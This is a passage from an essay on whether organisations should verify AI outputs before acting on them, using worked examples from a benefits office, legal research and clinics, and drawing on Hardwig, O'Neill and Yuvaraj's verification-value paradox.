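| 20% | 90 | 75 |

Using the AI at once is better if the chance that the system is bad is below 12.5%. The delay objection is therefore sometimes correct, especially when the existing service is poor and there is already good evidence from similar organisations. But it can't justify using a system the office knows nothing about, because the office needs some evidence to put the chance below 12.5%.

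The office can also make the delay much shorter. Redoing 300 old files at an hour each would take four caseworkers about two weeks. If the AI turned out to be the good one, a two-week delay would have caused about four extra wrong letters.

### Whether AI faces a double standard

Claimants never accepted the risk of a careless caseworker, so requiring checks only for AI may seem unfair. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply to an academic critic of legal AI, makes this complaint about law. It says that lawyers also misstate judgments, rely on summaries and miss later changes in the law, and, without giving figures, that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on. A lawyer who commented on the article, also without figures, reported never having seen this in more than 30 years of practice and replied that older research methods at least led to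 real cases.

The complaint is harder to dismiss in the benefits office. If caseworkers get 3% of letters wrong and nobody rereads them, the office needs a reason to demand more of an AI that gets 2% wrong. The third premise provides one, because people and AI systems can make very different patterns of errors even when their error rates are equal.

Suppose 50 caseworkers each write 200 letters a year, and a rule about disability supplements affects 5% of all letters. If one caseworker misunderstands the rule, about 10 letters a year will be wrong. If the AI system writes all the letters and misapplies the rule every time, 500 will be wrong. Colleagues may notice one caseworker's mistake because their own letters differ, but the AI's letters would all misapply the rule in the same way. Asking the AI again may not help because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model that consistently learned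 an error in training will repeat it in all its answers. They also cite research in which models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often did worse.

But a repeated error is unusually easy to find in a sample. If 5% of letters misapply the rule and reviewers recognise 60% of those errors, checking 100 letters gives the office about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single correction to the system may then fix the other letters, whereas a similar misunderstanding among 50 caseworkers would require retraining all of them. The third premise therefore strongly supports testing the system before release and after each update, but only weakly supports reading all 10,000 letters.

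Organisations also do more to verify people before relying on them than the complaint suggests. Lawyers pass exams, and new caseworkers go through training and probation. These tests work fairly well because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. Someone who can explain the law of negligence is unlikely to invent a court case by accident, but an AI system might do both in the same paragraph. Treating people and AI equally therefore means asking for equally good evidence that each is reliable, which may require a different test.

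The double-standard complaint is fair when organisations demand perfection from AI but don't measure their staff's work. An office that tests the AI on 300 files should also have some letters written by caseworkers judged in the same way, without telling the judges which letters are the AI's. Otherwise it can't know whether the AI is an improvement.

### Grounds for a decision

The fourth premise may be too strong, since an organisation can accept responsibility whatever its grounds for relying on the AI. Williams points out that a lawyer who certifies an AI-assisted filing takes personal responsibility for it but doesn't assert that relying on the AI was appropriate. Similarly, the benefits office could promise to compensate anyone who receives a wrong letter.

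That promise would be valuable to claimants who discovered the error. But answering for a decision also means giving the person affected a reason for it. "The system wrote it" is a reason only if the office has evidence that the system usually gets such decisions right. A caseworker's signature isn't evidence of that, and as Green argued about government algorithms, it can make a faulty system easier to defend.

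The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work that institutions are wrong to aim for more trust, because trusting the untrustworthy is harmful. They should first be trustworthy, meaning competent, honest and reliable, and then give people evidence to judge this for themselves. A benefits office that advertises "human review" without measuring what its reviewers catch is seeking trust before it knows whether its review is reliable. O'Neill also warned that targets and paperwork can distort professional work without making it more trustworthy, so an office can't meet the fourth premise just by producing more records.

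Having grounds to rely on an AI's answer doesn't require understanding how the AI produced it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts from the fact that everyone believes far more than they could check. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the evidence. But they have good reasons to believe that experts have, and Hardwig considers this enough to make their belief rational. People who tried to judge everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

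By this reasoning, the office might rely on an AI system as a patient relies on a cardiologist, but the comparison is imperfect because Hardwig's layperson has good reasons to think the expert carried out the necessary inquiry. An AI system can produce a convincing sentence about a claimant's income whether or not it used the payslip. Its explanation may not show whether it did, since Liu and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning often didn't reflect how they reached their answers.

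The office's grounds for trusting the system therefore have to come from people who compared the system's letters with the correct ones. These people have the expert's role in Hardwig's account, and neither the caseworker nor the claimant has to repeat their work.

### Where checking has to stop

Those testers rely on things they haven't checked, such as the payslips in the old files. A payslip could be forged, and the employer who confirms it could be lying. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes the same problem with testimony. If Alice's word needs Bill's confirmation, and Bill's needs Carly's, the checks either go in a circle or never end. Hardwig accepts that people can check one expert by asking others, but says this only extends and refines their reliance on experts. If every check depends on something unchecked, requiring verification before reliance may seem impossible.

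In *The Philosophy of Reid*, an edition of his work, Reid argues that all reasoning starts from first principles that reasoning can't prove, such as mathematical axioms and the evidence of the senses, and that these principles "disdain to be tried by reason". A caseworker doesn't need to prove that their eyes work before reading a payslip. But a tax database is not a first principle, so Reid's argument doesn't tell the office which records to trust.

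Verification before reliance requires a defined check, not certainty. Each further check is worth doing only if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. At an error rate of 2%, checking every letter once is worth the $170,000 a year it costs in staff time and delay. A second check would cost the same but catch at most 60% of the remaining 80 errors, preventing at most $96,000 of harm, so the office should stop after the first.

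What the last check relies on also matters. Hardwig argues that a sound chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. AI models that only read each other's answers never reach that point, and Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI that evaluates AI without any outside source of truth. A check is better if it ends with something the AI didn't produce, such as a payslip, a published judgment or what later happened to a patient. These can all be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the AI's output.

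Liu and colleagues propose keeping a record of who has validated which claim, with its evidence and limits, so that others can build on the check. If ten offices use the same explanation of a housing rule, one expert could check it for all of them. Verification would take much less work, but any mistake the expert made would reach all ten offices, so the most widely used explanations would deserve a check by a second expert.

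### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the net value of AI in legal work is often negligible because of the checking it requires. Net value is the time and money AI saves minus the time and money spent checking its output. Yuvaraj thinks the checking tends to increase with the savings, because AI systems have no structural link to the truth, their workings are opaque, and lawyers have strict duties of honesty.

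Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives an example of research that would take a lawyer ten hours by hand. An AI system does it almost at once and cites 25 cases. The lawyer then has to confirm that each case exists and supports the argument, which could take eight hours or more by the article's estimate.

The example is weaker evidence against using AI than it looks, because a lawyer working by hand would also have to read the cases. If reading takes 15 minutes a case, it accounts for 6.25 of the original ten hours, so the AI can still save up to 3.75 hours of searching and drafting. That saving disappears if the lawyer also has to repeat the search to find what the AI missed. Yuvaraj's paradox is therefore most convincing for omissions, where the only good check may be to do the work again.

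It is less convincing as a general law. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls it a hypothesis and explains that the more people trust AI, the more serious its mistakes become and the more important it is to check for them. But a check can become more important without taking longer. If a new system drafts a brief in one minute instead of ten, the lawyer still has the same number of cases to read. Lawyers who used the faster system to produce more briefs would spend more time checking, but they would also finish more briefs.

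The Slaw article reasonably criticises Yuvaraj for giving no measurements of how long lawyers take with and without AI. It also argues that lawyers have always verified junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, so checking is part of the job and not extra work created by AI. This is true of reading cases, but less so of searching for cases that don't exist, which lawyers rarely had to do before. The article's own claim that editing a mediocre draft is faster than writing from scratch also needs timing data, and whether it holds probably depends on the task. AI is most useful for work that is slow to do and quick to check, such as finding one clause in a thousand pages of contracts.

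Where checking does cancel the saving, it doesn't follow that lawyers may skip the check. Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification expensive:

- decline the work
- do it without the tool
- divide it up, and use the tool only for parts that the lawyer can verify
- use the tool and verify everything, whatever the cost
- verify what is practical, and accept responsibility for the remaining risk

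The third option seems best for much legal work. A lawyer could have the AI find possible authorities, then personally choose among them and read them. The fifth option is the most dangerous for clients, because they bear most of the risk of saving the lawyer time.

Whether the effort of checking is bearable also depends on what happens to people who don't check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because the sanctions, malpractice claims and reputational damage they risk by not checking outweigh the effort. These risks don't always deter lawyers from skipping the check, as the hundreds in Charlotin's database show. The size of the penalty is also a poor guide to whether a check is justified, since a lost case is just as serious for the client when the lawyer's fine is small.

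The fifth premise is therefore true of many checks, such as looking up citations and comparing figures with records, but not of all. When an organisation cannot practically check the output well enough, it has to test the system on similar work or not use it.

### Two thought experiments

Two clinics use the same AI system to decide which patients need an urgent appointment. In both clinics, 2% of the system's decisions are wrong, and nobody checks individual decisions. The first clinic tested the system on 1,000 old cases, so it knows the approximate error rate. The second bought the system after a good demonstration and knows nothing about its error rate.

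Patients have done equally well at both clinics, but the second clinic was lucky, because it would have bought the system on the same evidence even if 10% of the system's decisions had been wrong. It also can't give an injured patient a good reason for having relied on the system, whereas the first clinic can report what it measured and how its own doctors did on the same cases.

Knowing the initial error rate also helps a clinic notice later changes. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 4%. If both clinics then review 500 recent decisions, each will find about 20 errors. The first clinic expected about ten, so it has reason to investigate the update, but the second has no earlier error rate to compare with.

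The first clinic deserves less credit if it had already signed the contract and would have used the system whatever the test showed, because its knowledge would then have protected nobody at the time of purchase. The second clinic would have had a much better defence if it had read a published test on similar patients. The fourth premise therefore requires evidence that could have changed the decision, but an organisation doesn't always have to produce that evidence itself.

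In the second thought experiment, a drafting system is so accurate that human review makes the results worse. It gets 10 of the benefits office's 10,000 letters wrong. Reviewers catch six of these, but they also request changes that would introduce errors into 0.5% of the correct letters, or about 50. If the office makes every change, it will send about 54 wrong letters instead of 10.

A defender of human review could propose that a second caseworker decide whenever a reviewer wants to change a letter. About 56 letters would reach the second caseworker, and the AI would be right in 50 of them. If the second caseworker decides correctly 90% of the time, reviewing all 10,000 letters would reduce the number of wrong letters sent from 10 to about 9.6.

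Hardwig thinks that in this situation "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". The situation is plausible, since physicians using CORA did worse overall than CORA alone. Concern for claimants can't justify a rule that requires a person to check every output if the rule results in worse letters for them.

But the office can't know that it has such a system without testing it, and the usual test would make the system look about five times worse than it is. A sample of 1,000 letters would contain about one real error, but the reviewers would report five or six, most of them imaginary. The office would need a better source of correct answers, such as several experts working through the same file together, or the results of appeals. As a system gets more accurate, the case for ordinary review gets weaker, but it also gets harder to establish that the system is that accurate.

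Some output checks would still be useful, such as a program that compares incomes with tax records. If the program only flags mismatches, and a caseworker resolves them using the documents, it should introduce errors into very few correct letters.

### The version that survives

A duty to check every output is too strong. It fails when reviewers do more harm than good, when waiting is worse than most mistakes, or when the only adequate check is to redo all the work. Requiring verification first is reasonable for narrow checks that take little effort and give a clear answer, such as whether a cited case exists.

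A duty to test every system is easier to defend, because it fits the argument about repeated errors and explains what the second clinic did wrong. But fully testing an AI that suggests titles for internal meetings would be wasteful, and no advance test can cover everything people do with a general office assistant, as West Midlands Police discovered.

The defensible version of the argument is that before an organisation acts on an AI output, it should have evidence that doing so is better for the people affected than the available alternative. The evidence should be stronger when a mistake would be more harmful or harder to reverse. For thousands of similar letters, most of the evidence should come from testing the system. For a single intelligence report, it has to come from checking the report's claims. A decision to end a family's housing support needs both a system test and a check of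 the individual output, unless the test shows that checking outputs makes decisions worse.

Unlike the stricter versions, this one relies on someone to judge how harmful a mistake would be, and an organisation that wants to use a system has a reason to call the harm small. Some US agencies may have done this when they reclassified their systems. A regulator or legislature could limit this by requiring organisations, at a minimum, to measure and publish the error rates of both the AI and the process it replaces when it is used for decisions about people who can't check those decisions.
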